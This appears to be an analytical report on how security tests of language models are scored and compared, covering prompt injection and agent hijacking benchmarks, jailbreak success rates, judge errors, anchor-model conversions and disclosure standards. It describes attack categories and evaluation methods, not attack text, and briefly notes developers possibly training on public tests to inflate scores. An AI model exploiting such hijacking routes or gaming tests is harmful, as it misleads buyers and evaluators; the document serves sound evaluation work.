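Pooling has one clear advantage, because ten scenarios are too few to justify half the weight. An exact 95 percent confidence interval for 2 passes in 10 runs from about 3 to 56 percent. Across that interval, with everything else fixed, DeepSeek's overall score could range from 77.1 to 82.5. Even the top of that range is below 86.4, so the choice of weights matters more here than chance variation in the ten scenarios.

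But pooling makes sense only if the two benchmarks measure the same thing, and their pass rates of 20 and 98 percent show that they don't. The pooled result also depends on how many cases the tester happened to run. Superagent first planned a single AgentDojo scenario, then expanded the set to ten. If it had run 510 scenarios with the same pass rate, pooling would have given 59.02, the published score.

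A tester who pools the cases in one area should pool them in the other areas too. The published figures are enough to do this for DeepSeek.

| Area | Benchmarks weighted equally | All cases pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 84.42 | 74.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 93.50 | 93.5 |
| Prompt injection | 59.02 | 96.5 |
| Data extraction | 62.20 | 38.9 |
| Factual grounding | 95.35 | 95.4 |
| Overall | 78.90 | 79.7 |

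In the first and fourth areas, DeepSeek did worse on the larger benchmark. It refused 70.5 percent of the 400 HarmBench requests but about 98 percent of the 60 in StrongREJECT. It resisted only 36.4 percent of TensorTrust's 500 extraction attacks but passed about 88 percent of the 25 prompts about personal data. Pooling gives the larger benchmark more weight, so it lowers both results, and these losses almost cancel the gain on prompt injection. The 86.4 figure comes from using a different rule in only one area, the one where that rule helps DeepSeek most.

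Claude's overall score under full pooling would be about 93.6, so the gap would be 14 points. (Claude's published data-extraction score, 80.5, seems to be a slip for 80.3, because only the lower figure gives the published total of 94.95.)

Equal weights are therefore easier to defend as the default within an area, provided each benchmark has enough cases. For the prompt injection score, it would have been better to run more AgentDojo scenarios. Until someone does, a report should give the two results separately, as 2 of 10 and 500 of 510.

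It is also unclear what counted as a failure in AgentDojo. Ubicloud lists the benchmark's measure as "task-success", so in some of the eight failures DeepSeek might have ignored the attacker but not finished the user's task. Those would be reliability failures, which a security score should probably leave out.

The study's adaptive results leave it unclear which benchmark to trust. On prompt injection, attackers had 5 confirmed successes in 12 against DeepSeek, a much worse result than a score of 96.5 would suggest, but they also had 11 in 12 against Nemotron 3 Ultra, which scored 99.41 on the standard benchmarks.

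A buyer can choose weights that fit the planned use. If the museum's assistant can send e-mails, the AgentDojo scenarios deserve more weight because they involve tool calls. The score also includes factual grounding, which matters to the museum but isn't resistance to attack. Without grounding, DeepSeek's score would be 74.8 and its gap to Claude about 20 points. The museum should fix its weights before seeing the results, since almost any model can gain a few points from weights chosen afterwards. DeepSeek comes last of the four under every weighting tried here, so its rank depends much less on the weights than the size of the gap does.

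## When scores from different firms can be compared

Superagent gave all four of its models the same tests, so its ranking compares like with like. Buyers often have to choose between models that no single firm has tested together. Suppose firm A gives model X a security score of 90 and firm B gives model Y 80. The museum might conclude that X is safer, but that follows only if five premises hold:

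1. Both firms tested the same kind of object, such as the weights alone or the weights behind a particular filter.
2. Both measured the same quantity, such as the chance that a jailbreak works within ten tries.
3. The scores use a common scale, or the museum can convert one to the other.
4. The gap between the scores is larger than the errors in them.
5. Both firms tested the versions now on offer, at about the same time.

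Firms that test the same named model may be testing different configurations of it. The software developer Willison describes how Microsoft's Azure got a low benchmark score of 80 percent for gpt-oss-120b. Azure was running an old version of vLLM, a program for serving models, which ignored the customer's choice of reasoning effort and treated every request as "medium". Microsoft has since fixed the fault. A security firm that tested through Azure before then would have measured the model at medium effort, whatever setting it had chosen. No formula can correct such a result, so someone has to rerun the test on a named endpoint or on the downloaded weights.

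Tests of GLM-5.2 show how the quantity measured can differ. In July 2026, CAISI tried to hijack agents running on the model with 31 public attacks, using whichever had worked best in a trial round for each task and route. None succeeded, and CAISI judged the model probably more robust to hijacking than other open-weight models. That month, F5 Labs gave it a CASI score of 46.58, far below Qwen3.5-397B's 81.13. The results could both be right, because CAISI tested whether instructions planted in e-mails, calendar entries or documents could take over an agent, while CASI also covers ordinary jailbreaks. Readers could make a fair comparison only if CAISI and F5 Labs both published results by type of attack.

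Differences in scale are easy to overlook when both scores run from 0 to 100. In November 2025, F5 Labs gave Microsoft's Phi-4 a CASI score of 78.12. Subtracting that score from 100 does not give an attack success rate. The result is about 22, while Chang and colleagues measured success rates of about 6 percent for single-turn attacks on Phi-4 and 54 percent for multi-turn attacks. Results for models that both firms have tested can sometimes be used to convert one firm's scores to the other's scale.

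Chance errors are the easiest to handle. If firm A's margin of error is 3 points and firm B's is 4, the margin on the difference is √(3² + 4²), or 5 points. Larger tests reduce this margin but not the errors that come from the method. Cisco's two tests of gpt-oss-20b gave multi-turn rates 40 points apart, so a 20-point gap between two firms could easily come from their methods. If both firms have checked their judges against human labels, correcting for judge errors removes part of the method error.

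Scores from different dates may not be comparable, even for a model that hasn't changed. F5's CASI score for gpt-oss-120b fell from 75.78 in April 2026 to 64.33 in June, when other models' scores also dropped. In August 2025, F5's leaderboard team switched to a set of 10,000 prompts written entirely by AI agents, and the average score fell by 12.5 percent. A firm can still compare newer models with older ones if it keeps its old prompts and runs them on the newer models.

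Version names can mislead too. F5's November 2025 table lists "DeepSeek-R1" at 72.60, but this is probably a shortened name for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a much smaller Llama model that DeepSeek retrained on R1's answers. That model scored 72.13 in F5's September table, while R1-0528, an update of the full-size model, scored only 58.77 in August. A buyer who took the November entry for the full R1 would think R1 much safer than F5 had found it.

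### The case against comparing success rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* makes the general argument with a medical example. If one trial reports two-year survival on a new drug and another reports three-year survival on the old one, adding more patients cannot make the comparison fair, because the two figures estimate different things.

Attack success rates are estimates, and two of them can be compared if they meet two conditions. First, the quantities they estimate must be worth comparing even if the testers knew them exactly, which the paper calls "conceptual coherence". Second, each rate must accurately measure its own quantity, which the paper calls "measurement validity".

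The paper's main example of an incoherent comparison is a published one between two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model. The first method succeeded on 89 percent of requests and the second on 31 percent. But the first collected 392 answers per request and needed only one to succeed, while the second collected a single answer. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per try has a 98 percent chance of at least one success in 392 tries.

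The researchers then measured the effect of repetition alone. They sent 160 requests, with no jailbreak, to another Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. The judge flagged at least one answer for 83 percent of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31 percent for the same requests with one try each, and 88 percent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so 83 and 88 percent aren't strictly comparable either. Still, the extra tries may account for most of the best method's apparent power.

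The same 160 requests also show how a rate can fail to measure what it is supposed to. The requests are meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, but one asks how paid subscriptions on adult websites work. Of the ten requests about politics, the researchers found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two harmless questions. A model that sensibly answers the harmless questions scores worse than one that refuses them.

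A judge's error rates can also differ between models. In another of the paper's examples, half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge classifies 80 percent of the answers from each system correctly. Yet it reports a success rate of 46 percent for system A and 60 percent for system B. It follows that the judge recognises 76 percent of the successful attacks on A and wrongly flags 16 percent of the failed ones, while for B it recognises 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent. The paper cites a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe style of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

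### Whether rankings survive

Even when the scores are wrong, the order of the models is still reliable if the error affects every model in the same way. For example, if a judge is too lenient with every model, all the rates rise together and the safest model still ranks first.

The comparison fails when the error depends on the model. With the error rates in the last example, system A would look safer than B even if A's true attack success rate were up to 23 percentage points higher. The number of tries can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose attacks on model X always succeed for 10 of 100 goals and never for the rest, while each try against model Y has a 2 percent chance of succeeding for any goal. With one try per goal, the attack success rate is 10 percent for X and 2 percent for Y. With fifty tries, it is still 10 percent for X but about 64 percent for Y.

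F5's monthly tables allow a test of the reply within one firm. For every pair of models that appears in two tables, a reader can check whether both put the pair in the same order. Kendall's tau summarises the result:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Here *C* is the number of pairs in the same order and *D* is the number in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means that as many pairs disagree as agree, and −1 means complete reversal.

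Between July and August 2026, the CASI scores of the six models in both top tens rose by 5 to 16 points, but only 1 of the 15 pairs changed order, so tau was 0.87. This is consistent with the reply, since the ranking barely changed even though the scores did. Between May and June, seven models appeared in both tables, 6 of 21 pairs changed order, and tau was 0.43. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed first and second. All six changes were among the other five models, which had been within about 5 points of one another in May.

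Changing the test seems to preserve the order of models with very different scores but not of models with similar scores. These calculations leave out models that dropped out of the top ten, so the true agreement may be lower. F5 Labs (2026) also reports that, of 26 models tested with one jailbreak technique, the most resistant are those at the top of its CASI leaderboard, which supports the view that different tests agree on the top models.

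### Simula's comparison without correct answers

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem under more controlled conditions. Most of the team works at the Norwegian research institute Simula. The paper considers a public agency that must choose between two models when there is no Norwegian-language safety test with agreed correct answers.

Their tool, SimpleAudit, gives three language models separate roles. The auditor plays a user and probes for bad behaviour, the target answers, and the judge grades the conversation from 0 for a critical failure to 4 for the safest result. The score is the average grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

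$$\text{Score} = \frac{100}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i$$

*N* is the number of scenarios and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the grade in scenario *i*. The tool reports the share of critical failures separately, since a good average can hide them.

Without correct answers, the researchers couldn't check whether a score was right. They checked instead whether the tool behaved as a measuring instrument should.

- To see whether the score responds to a known difference, they compared ordinary models with copies whose refusals someone had removed. With a reasonably capable auditor and judge, a random run of the ordinary model outscored a random run of the altered copy 89 to 100 percent of the time.
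- To see whether the score reflects the target, they varied all three roles and measured how much of the variation each explained. On a scale from 0 to 1, the target scored 0.52, the auditor 0.28 and the judge 0.25. (The measure, partial eta squared, sets the other factors aside each time, so the values can add up to more than 1.)
- To see whether the score is stable, they ran each test ten times and compared smaller sets of runs with the ten-run average. For ordinary models, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from that average and a set of nine runs only 0.9 points away.

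The last result is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. Leaving out one of ten numbers always shifts the average by a ninth of that number's distance from it, and 8.3 divided by 9 is 0.9. The figure is therefore small because of arithmetic, however unstable the runs are. The spread of single runs gives a more useful estimate. It suggests that a ten-run average is typically almost 3 points away from the average of a very long series, which is still close enough to detect a 10-point difference between two models.

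The most important finding for comparing scores across firms is the difference between judges and auditors. Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5 as a reference judge. Their two larger local judges often disagreed with it, but usually by only one step. They graded as minor or harmless about 10 percent of the conversations that GPT-5 considered serious. The figure was 4 percent when GPT-5 judged again and 44 percent for the smallest local judge. If a capable judge is a little too strict with every model, subtracting one model's score from another's removes most of the error.

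The effect of changing the auditor doesn't cancel out in this way, because the auditor determines which behaviour the test reveals. With GPT-5 as the auditor, even the ordinary models scored so badly that the differences between them almost disappeared. Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* calls this a "Goldilocks problem", because a weak auditor finds too little and a strong one breaks every model. Two security firms with attackers of different strength could therefore disagree about whether two models differ.

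In a trial comparison, the researchers tested a Norwegian model, Borealis, against Google's Gemma 3 in 36 scenarios. Borealis led at all four sizes tested, by 0.8, 14.2, 7.0 and 6.0 points, and only the 0.8-point lead was within the noise. But in the scenarios about language, Borealis had more critical failures than Gemma at three of the four sizes. Even with the same auditor and judge throughout, which model was safer depended on the category of scenario.

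The researchers validated the tool on only eight scenarios, and every model they used for this except GPT-5 came from the Qwen3.5 family. They didn't compare the grades with human judgments. A model and its altered copy also differ more than most pairs a buyer would compare. The claim that judge errors mostly cancel is partly an inference, because Gautam and colleagues didn't measure how much the judges disagreed about order rather than level.

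The paper also applied the same checks to Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, and at least one of Petri's 38 scores passed. Even so, according to the paper, "scores from different instruments are not directly comparable", and changing the auditor, the judge or the scenarios creates a new instrument. By that standard, each security firm's test is a separate instrument.

### Open-weight models that two firms have tested

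Comparing two firms' rankings of the same open-weight models would be the best test of the reply, but few models appear in both rankings. F5's public leaderboards list only the top ten models, which leaves out most weak ones. At least nine of the ten entries on F5 Labs' CASI board in November 2026 were closed models.

Government tests provide a little more evidence. NIST says CAISI tested DeepSeek V3.1, two versions of DeepSeek R1 and four American models, including gpt-oss. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek's models gave harmful answers in 95 to 100 percent of tests with public jailbreaks, compared with 5 to 12 percent for the American models.

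| Model | Tester and date | Result | Safer when | Endpoint and filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Chang and colleagues, November 2025 | 6.35% single-turn, 54.20% multi-turn | Lower | API or local, not specified; filters unknown |
| Phi-4 | F5 Labs, November 2025 | CASI 78.12, agentic resistance 87.34 | Higher | Not stated |
| gpt-oss-20b | Chang and colleagues, November 2025 | 6.35% single-turn, 39.66% multi-turn | Lower | API or local, not specified; filters unknown |
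| gpt-oss-20b | F5 Labs, September 2025 | Agentic resistance 76.65 | Higher | Not stated |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Chang and colleagues, November 2025 | 16.70% single-turn, 87.02% multi-turn | Lower | API or local, not specified; filters unknown |
| Llama 3.3 70B | F5 Labs, August 2025 | Agentic resistance 62.08 | Higher | Not stated |
| gpt-oss-120b | Cisco, 2026 | 7.24% single-turn, 61.22% multi-turn | Lower | No added filters or system prompt |
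| gpt-oss-120b | F5 Labs, June and August 2026 | CASI 64.33 (June), agentic resistance 86.27 (August) | Higher | Not stated |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Chang and colleagues, November 2025 | 18.07% single-turn, 79.65% multi-turn | Lower | API or local, not specified; filters unknown |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | CAISI, September 2025, as reported by TechRepublic | 95–100% with public jailbreaks (range for DeepSeek's models) | Lower | Weights run locally |
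| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | No successful hijacking with public attacks | Lower | Weights run on CAISI's rented servers |
| GLM-5.2 | F5 Labs, July 2026 | CASI 46.58 | Higher | Not stated |

Cisco's multi-turn rate and F5's agentic resistance score are the closest match, since both involve attackers who work in several steps. Three models have both scores from 2025. Cisco's order, from safest to least safe, is gpt-oss-20b, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3. F5's order swaps the first two. The two orders agree on two of the three pairs of models, so Kendall's tau is 0.33.

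That result is almost uninformative because three models have only six possible orders, and half of them would agree with F5's at least this well. Even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six. The firms would need to rank at least four shared models in the same order to bring that probability below 5 percent.

Matching different sizes of the same model would also change the result. F5 gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 a score of 59.87, the worst of the group, while Cisco tested the 1-billion-parameter version and found it the safest. Treating both as "Gemma 3" would give a tau of −0.33, which suggests that the firms disagree more than they agree.

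CAISI and Cisco both found DeepSeek V3.1 easier to attack than gpt-oss, although NIST doesn't say which size of gpt-oss CAISI used. Cisco's single-turn attacks on V3.1 succeeded 18 percent of the time, while the public jailbreaks CAISI used succeeded at least 95 percent of the time. The shared ranking again fits the pattern that large differences between models remain when the test changes. National interest could have influenced how NIST presented the results, since its announcement quotes the Secretary of Commerce saying that "American AI dominates". But Cisco's separate result makes it unlikely that the ranking is an artefact of CAISI's methods.

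A buyer can't yet tell whether two firms agree about Kimi K3's security, because there are no comparable scores for it. The summary of results from CAISI and its British counterpart contains no jailbreak success rate, and the jailbreak score in Agarwal's audit, which Anzen Research published, can't be tied to one configuration.

### Anchor models

If two firms have tested some of the same models, those models can serve as anchors for converting one firm's scores to the other's. Open-weight models suit this purpose because both firms can run identical files.

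Suppose firm A publishes attack success rates and firm B publishes a resistance score from 0 to 100. Firm A has tested model X, with a rate of 15 percent, and firm B has tested model Y, with a score of 80. The firms then take four steps:

1. They choose two anchors, P and Q, and agree on the files and settings.
2. Each firm runs its own test on both. Firm A gets 10 percent for P and 40 percent for Q. Firm B gets 90 for P and 70 for Q.
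3. They draw a line through the two points. A drop of 20 points on B's scale matches a rise of 30 points on A's, so

$$\text{converted rate} = 10 + 1.5\times(90-\text{score})$$

4. They convert Y's score of 80, which gives 25 percent. On this estimate, X is safer than Y by 10 points.

Two anchors can't show whether the conversion works, because a straight line fits any two points. The firms need a third anchor. Suppose firm B gives model R a score of 78, which converts to 28 percent. If firm A measures 30 percent, the conversion is off by only 2 points, and the 10-point gap between X and Y looks believable. If firm A measures 46 percent, the conversion is off by 18 points, which is more than the gap itself, so the gap is unreliable.

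The three models that both Cisco and F5 tested fail this check. A line through the results for Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 predicts a multi-turn rate of about 68 percent for gpt-oss-20b, but Cisco measured 40 percent. These models are therefore not a sound basis for converting F5's agentic scores into Cisco's rates.

Adjusting scores by a fixed amount based on one anchor model is riskier still. The CASI score of gpt-oss-120b fell by 11.45 points between April and June 2026, but adding 11.45 to every June score to make it comparable with April's would give Claude Haiku 4.5 a score of 105 out of 100. That model's score had fallen by less than 5 points, so the new test was harder for some models than for others.

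Conversions are also unreliable outside the range of the anchors. In the example, a score of 98 from firm B would convert to minus 2 percent. Converting rates to log odds before fitting the line prevents impossible results, but the estimate for a model much safer than any anchor is still a guess.

CAISI links capability tests with a more elaborate method, item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from all the results together. A gain of 400 points on its scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI also used the method to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's result on a cyber benchmark from a subset of the tasks. The simplest form of the method assumes that one underlying ability explains all the results, which may not be true of security, given GLM-5.2's mixed record.

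### Shared attacks, exchanged transcripts and repeat tests

Anchors convert scores without explaining why they differ. Firms can find the cause by sharing parts of their tests.

The cheapest way to compare two firms' scores is for both to run the same few hundred attacks in addition to their own. They should draw these at random from both collections and send them to the same weights with the same settings. If firm A reports a score of 30 percent on the shared attacks and firm B reports 18 percent, the 12-point difference must come from chance or from the firms' software or judges. If their scores match on the shared attacks but differ on their own attacks, the difference comes from the choice of attacks. Firms that use adaptive attackers can share only the attack goals, because the attacker writes new messages each time.

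A shared set of attacks becomes less useful as developers learn to block it. CAISI concluded from its early hijacking experiments that evaluations need to adapt, because new systems may already block known attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted all the public attacks, so those attacks can't distinguish it from other models that did the same. CAISI saw a difference only when it used an automated attacker that developed new attacks for each model.

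Exchanging transcripts isolates the judges. Each firm stores its full conversations, removes its verdicts and gives the conversations to the other firm to mark. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Firm A's judge | Firm B's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model X, attacked by firm A | 12% | 20% |
| Model Y, attacked by firm B | 11% | 18% |

By either judge's standard, slightly more attacks succeed against X than against Y. But if the published scores were firm A's 12 percent for X and firm B's 18 percent for Y, X would look safer. That gap would come entirely from firm B's more lenient standard for success.

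Exchanging transcripts can't correct for differences in the firms' attacks, because the conversations have already taken place. If firm B's attacks are weaker, both judges' scores will make Y look too safe. A shared judge may also score one model more leniently than the other, so people still need to label a sample of transcripts from each. Firms may be reluctant to share transcripts that contain dangerous text and reveal their private attacks.

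Having a second laboratory repeat the test can check all five premises, but it costs the most. The second laboratory should first copy everything, including the endpoint, settings, attacks and judge, to see whether the original result holds. It can then change one part at a time. Both laboratories need to run the test several times to learn how much the scores normally vary.

Small public tests are the easiest to repeat. AVID (2026), a public database of AI failures, records a test of Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 with Garak, a freely available scanner. The entry lists the host, Together AI, and the exact set of attacks. The model passed 98 of 256 attempts, or 38 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 points. If a second laboratory got 60 percent from the same host, chance alone would not explain the difference.

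Scores that aren't comparable often can't be fixed after testing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes that fixing them requires very detailed logs, and it uses new experiments because the existing logs weren't good enough.

### Private and public attack sets

A developer can train a model on public attacks, deliberately or by accident, and the model may then resist those attacks without becoming safer in general. Private attacks reduce this risk, but outsiders can't check whether the prompts are harmful, whether they favor some models, or whether the firm changed them between tests.

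Capability tests suggest a real risk that training on material like a public test inflates a model's score. On SWE-bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75.3 and GPT-5.5 at 81.0. The gap was much wider on CAISI's private programming benchmark, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. GLM-5.2 may have benefited from such training, although the private benchmark may also be harder in ways that affect GLM-5.2 more.

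Security tests give mixed evidence on whether public attack methods lose their effect over time. In July 2025, F5 Labs reported that a well-known public method of gradual escalation was becoming less effective, while two methods it had developed in-house still worked well. It suspected developers of "teaching to the test". However, in Cisco's 2025 study of eight open-weight models, a strategy of the same type succeeded 64 percent of the time on average, the same as Cisco's multi-turn attacks overall. Developers of open-weight models may have done less to block it, or Cisco's version may have been different enough to get through. Outsiders can't repeat F5's comparison without its in-house methods, which are part of a product it sells.

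Publishing test prompts lets others find errors in them. Researchers could find the harmless questions among the 160 supposedly harmful requests only because the original study had published the requests. The same fault in a private set would lower the scores of helpful models without buyers knowing.

A firm can get much of the benefit of both publishing its attacks and keeping them private. It can keep most of them private, publish a random sample so that readers can judge their quality, and release the rest when it retires them. It can also let a second laboratory run the private set under a confidentiality agreement. Two firms could use the published sample as the shared set of attacks for comparing their scores, provided they replace it before developers have had time to train on it.

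## What a test report has to disclose

Buyers can rarely rerun a security test, so they depend on what the tester wrote down. The table lists conditions that can change a result and, for each one, a mistake that a careful reader could make if the report left that condition out.

| What to disclose | Wrong conclusion without it |
|---|---|
| Model version and numerical precision | A result for a smaller or rounded copy applies to the full model |
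| Host and region | The model behaves the same way on every host |
| Dates of the test | The result describes the endpoint as it is today |
| System prompt, or its absence | The model refuses on its own, when an instruction made it refuse |
| Reasoning mode and sampling settings | Two models differ, when only their settings did |
| Filters and their thresholds | The weights will resist the same attacks on a host without filters |
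| Attack categories, tries and messages allowed | A model that survives one try of one kind of attack is safe against persistent attackers |
| Judge, with error rates measured against human labels | A high success rate means a weak model, when the judge was lenient |
| Raw counts for each category | A gap of a few points is real, when it could be chance |
| Blocked and failed requests | The model resisted attacks that it never received |
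| Results on harmless prompts | A service that refuses nearly everything is a good one |
| Who paid, and what the tester sells | Nobody involved had anything to gain from the result |

A tester with an ordinary account may be unable to supply every item, because the host may not reveal its precision, its thresholds or any system prompt it adds. The tester should mark those items "unknown" rather than leave them blank. A blank could mean either that there was no filter or that nobody checked, so readers might not realize that a filter, rather than the model, may have produced a refusal.

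Failed requests, such as time-outs, are easy to overlook. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attacks, 90 succeed and 200 time out. Counting the time-outs as resisted attacks gives a success rate of 9 percent, and leaving them out gives 11.25 percent. If the report gives all three counts, readers can calculate either rate.

The record can be short. For the museum's assistant, most of it might read: "We tested an 8-bit copy on [host name] in Frankfurt from 3 to 5 November, with the museum's system prompt, reasoning off and the platform's filter set to medium. We sent 300 attacks in three categories, trying each once. The judge counted 42 successes, the filter blocked 61 attacks, and 4 requests failed. People checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and overturned 3. The service blocked 6 of 300 harmless questions. The museum paid for the test, and we also sell filters."

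### What current guidance covers

The closest match to this record is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from Canada's innovation department (ISED). ISED asks evaluators to state the test's purpose and method, the model or system and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It also asks for the judge's version and instructions, and the extent of human checking. The advice is not binding. It applies to systems as well as models, so in principle it covers a hosted open-weight model, but it doesn't mention the host, platform filters or blocked requests.

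*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance written specifically for outside testers, excludes security testing (red-team and safeguard tests), tests of agents, and the interpretation of results. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, and Australia's industry department published it as finished guidance on 24 July 2026. Its advice to check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample still applies to the automated judges used in jailbreak tests. UK AISI reports that evaluators have not yet agreed on how much to share or how flexible report templates should be.

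NIST's main document on the subject, AI 800-2, still appears to be a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March, and the Network's July guidance still linked to that first draft. Comments from Princeton University quote the draft's statement that it focuses on capabilities, although many of its practices also suit other properties, such as robustness. The intended readers include deployers and third-party evaluators, so a tester of a hosted model could use it, but NIST's announcement doesn't mention hosts or their filters.

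Several related NIST documents cover other ground:

- AI 800-3 deals with statistical uncertainty. NIST illustrates its method with 22 models on three capability benchmarks. The method could help with the raw counts in a security report, but it doesn't address what a host adds to a model.
- AI 200-2 sets out a four-stage way for organisations to design their own tests of AI systems. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a first draft, with comments due by 6 October 2026. A hosted service counts as a system, but tests that each organisation designs for itself won't necessarily be comparable.
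- SP 2400-801 is about uplift, meaning how much AI helps a person do something. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened the first draft for comment on 24 November. The office responsible is CAISI under a new name, CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

NIST has also outlined a general standard for AI testing, which it would hand over to standards bodies. It doesn't expect the draft to prescribe particular methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, asked in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) for an appendix with separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI.

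The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a technical specification on evaluating the quality of AI systems. The AI Standards Hub describes it as guidance for developers that gives no exact metrics or thresholds and leaves the details of testing to other standards. Third parties testing a cloud host would find few standards in it for their reports. The status of ISO/IEC's newer work on AI testing is unclear.

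Evaluators also have their own standard, AEF-1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes it as designed for third-party evaluations of developers' systems and reports that it fitted some other kinds of project imperfectly. A hosted open-weight model involves a hosting company as well as the developer, so AEF-1 may not fit it well either.

For now, a tester could start from ISED's list and add the host, its filters, the test dates, the blocked and failed requests, and the results on harmless prompts.

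### Three reports against the record

The table checks Cisco's 2025 paper, F5 Labs' July 2026 article on open-weight models, and the study that Ubicloud commissioned from Superagent.

| Item | Cisco | F5 Labs | Ubicloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and precision | Versions only | Versions for most scores, no precision | Versions only |
| Host and region | API or local, no host named | Missing | Host and country |
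| Test dates | Publication month only | Month of the scores | Publication date only |
| System prompt | Missing | Missing | None, unless a benchmark required one |
| Reasoning and sampling | Missing | Missing | Default or benchmark settings, not listed |
| Filters | Unknown to the testers | Missing | None added; hosts' own filters not described |
| Attack categories and budget | Mostly given; number of conversations per model unclear | Categories only | Mostly given; messages per attack idea missing |
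| Judge and its errors | GPT-3.5 Turbo for multi-turn attacks; no error rates | Missing | Each benchmark's own judge; no error rates |
| Raw counts | Calculable for single-turn attacks only | Missing | Given or calculable |
| Blocked and failed requests | Missing | Missing | Three blocks in the benchmarks; failures missing |
| Harmless prompts | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Funding and interests | Cisco staff using a Cisco product | F5 staff, with links to F5 products | Names Ubicloud as commissioner; editorial control not stated |

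Ubicloud's report is the most complete. F5 Labs wrote a short article rather than a technical paper, which explains some of the gaps. But it tells readers to interpret its CASI scores alongside the exact model version, the assessment date, the intended use and any compensating controls, and they can't fully do that without knowing which host and filters F5 used.

The gaps also make mistakes hard to resolve. F5 Labs writes that various Qwen models "all score in the 60-70s range", but the same article gives four Qwen models scores of 81.13, 58, 53 and 31. A list of the tested models with their counts would show whether the sentence refers to other models or is wrong. One chart in the article is "forward filled", meaning it repeats a model's last score in any month without a new one. A flat line could mean that the model stayed equally secure or that nobody tested it.

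Chang and colleagues logged response times and the number of tokens used. Publishing those logs could provide some of the evidence Cisco's paper lacks about whether a host's filter affected the results.

Their paper also shows why a report should give the number of prompts in each category. Each model received 65 prompts about malicious code and 21 that used a "complex jailbreak". At a success rate near 50 percent, the margins of error would be about 12 and 21 percentage points, compared with 3 for all 1,024 prompts. The paper describes the prompts both as balanced across categories and as a random selection, so readers can't tell how Cisco chose them.

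Small errors in a version name also make a test harder to repeat. Chang and colleagues give Mistral's version as "Large-Instruct-2047", but their own reference has 2407, so a second laboratory would have to guess which was right.

### Cisco's figures in the press

Cisco announced the study in a blog post that repeats the success rates and the overstated claim that multi-turn attacks worked 2 to 10 times as often. The post explains that the testers didn't know about any existing guardrails, but it leaves out the number of prompts and conversations, the judge, the mix of API and local access, and the warning about false positives and negatives. These details are in the full paper, which the post links to.

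ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show 'profound susceptibility'* omits further test conditions. It doesn't mention the unknown guardrails and lists only seven of the eight models, leaving out GLM-4.5-Air. It also introduces an error by stating that Gemma and Mistral had the highest single-turn success rates. Mistral's was the highest, but Gemma's was fourth.

ITPro also presented a tentative explanation as fact. Chang and colleagues inferred from developers' documents that differences in safety training "may factor into" the results. ITPro wrote that Llama models were the most susceptible to multi-turn attacks "because" Meta had left safety to the developers who use them. Cisco didn't test that explanation, and multi-turn attacks succeeded more often against Mistral Large-2 than against Llama.

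A news article can't include all twelve items, but a testing firm can put the most important ones in the sentence that journalists are likely to copy. Cisco's abstract instead claims "a systemic inability of current open-weight models to maintain safety guardrails" in long conversations. A version that states only what Cisco measured would be:

In tests Cisco published in November 2025, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote multi-turn attacks on eight open-weight models and judged whether each attack succeeded. It rated 26 to 93 percent of the attacks as successful, depending on the model. A separate set of single prompts succeeded 6 to 22 percent of the time. Cisco did not report the judge's error rate, where the models were hosted, or whether any filters were active.

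This version covers eight models instead of all open-weight models. It drops the ratio between the two rates because the tests used different requests, and it doesn't suggest a cause. The finding is still serious because even the lowest multi-turn rate is about one in four.

### Who gains from a result

Cisco, F5 and Superagent sell or want to sell protection for AI models, so they may gain when unprotected models look weak. A host that pays for a test may want its models to look safe, or may want customers to buy its filters. Developers benefit from good scores. At a workshop described by Princeton CITP, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, criticised the usual arrangement, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

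Still, security companies have the staff and attack collections that large tests require, and buyers would have far fewer results for open-weight models without them. Some findings also go against the sponsor's apparent interest. Ubicloud has promoted an open-source alternative to ChatGPT Enterprise, yet a study it commissioned found Claude safer than all three open-weight models tested.

Readers can allow for a testing firm's conflict of interest more precisely if the firm discloses how that conflict could have affected the work. Raw counts let readers recalculate the rates without relying on the firm's interpretation. But readers can't use the counts to correct for a slanted choice of attacks, so the firm should also state whether it finalized the models, attacks and scoring rules before seeing any results, and whether it left any runs unpublished.

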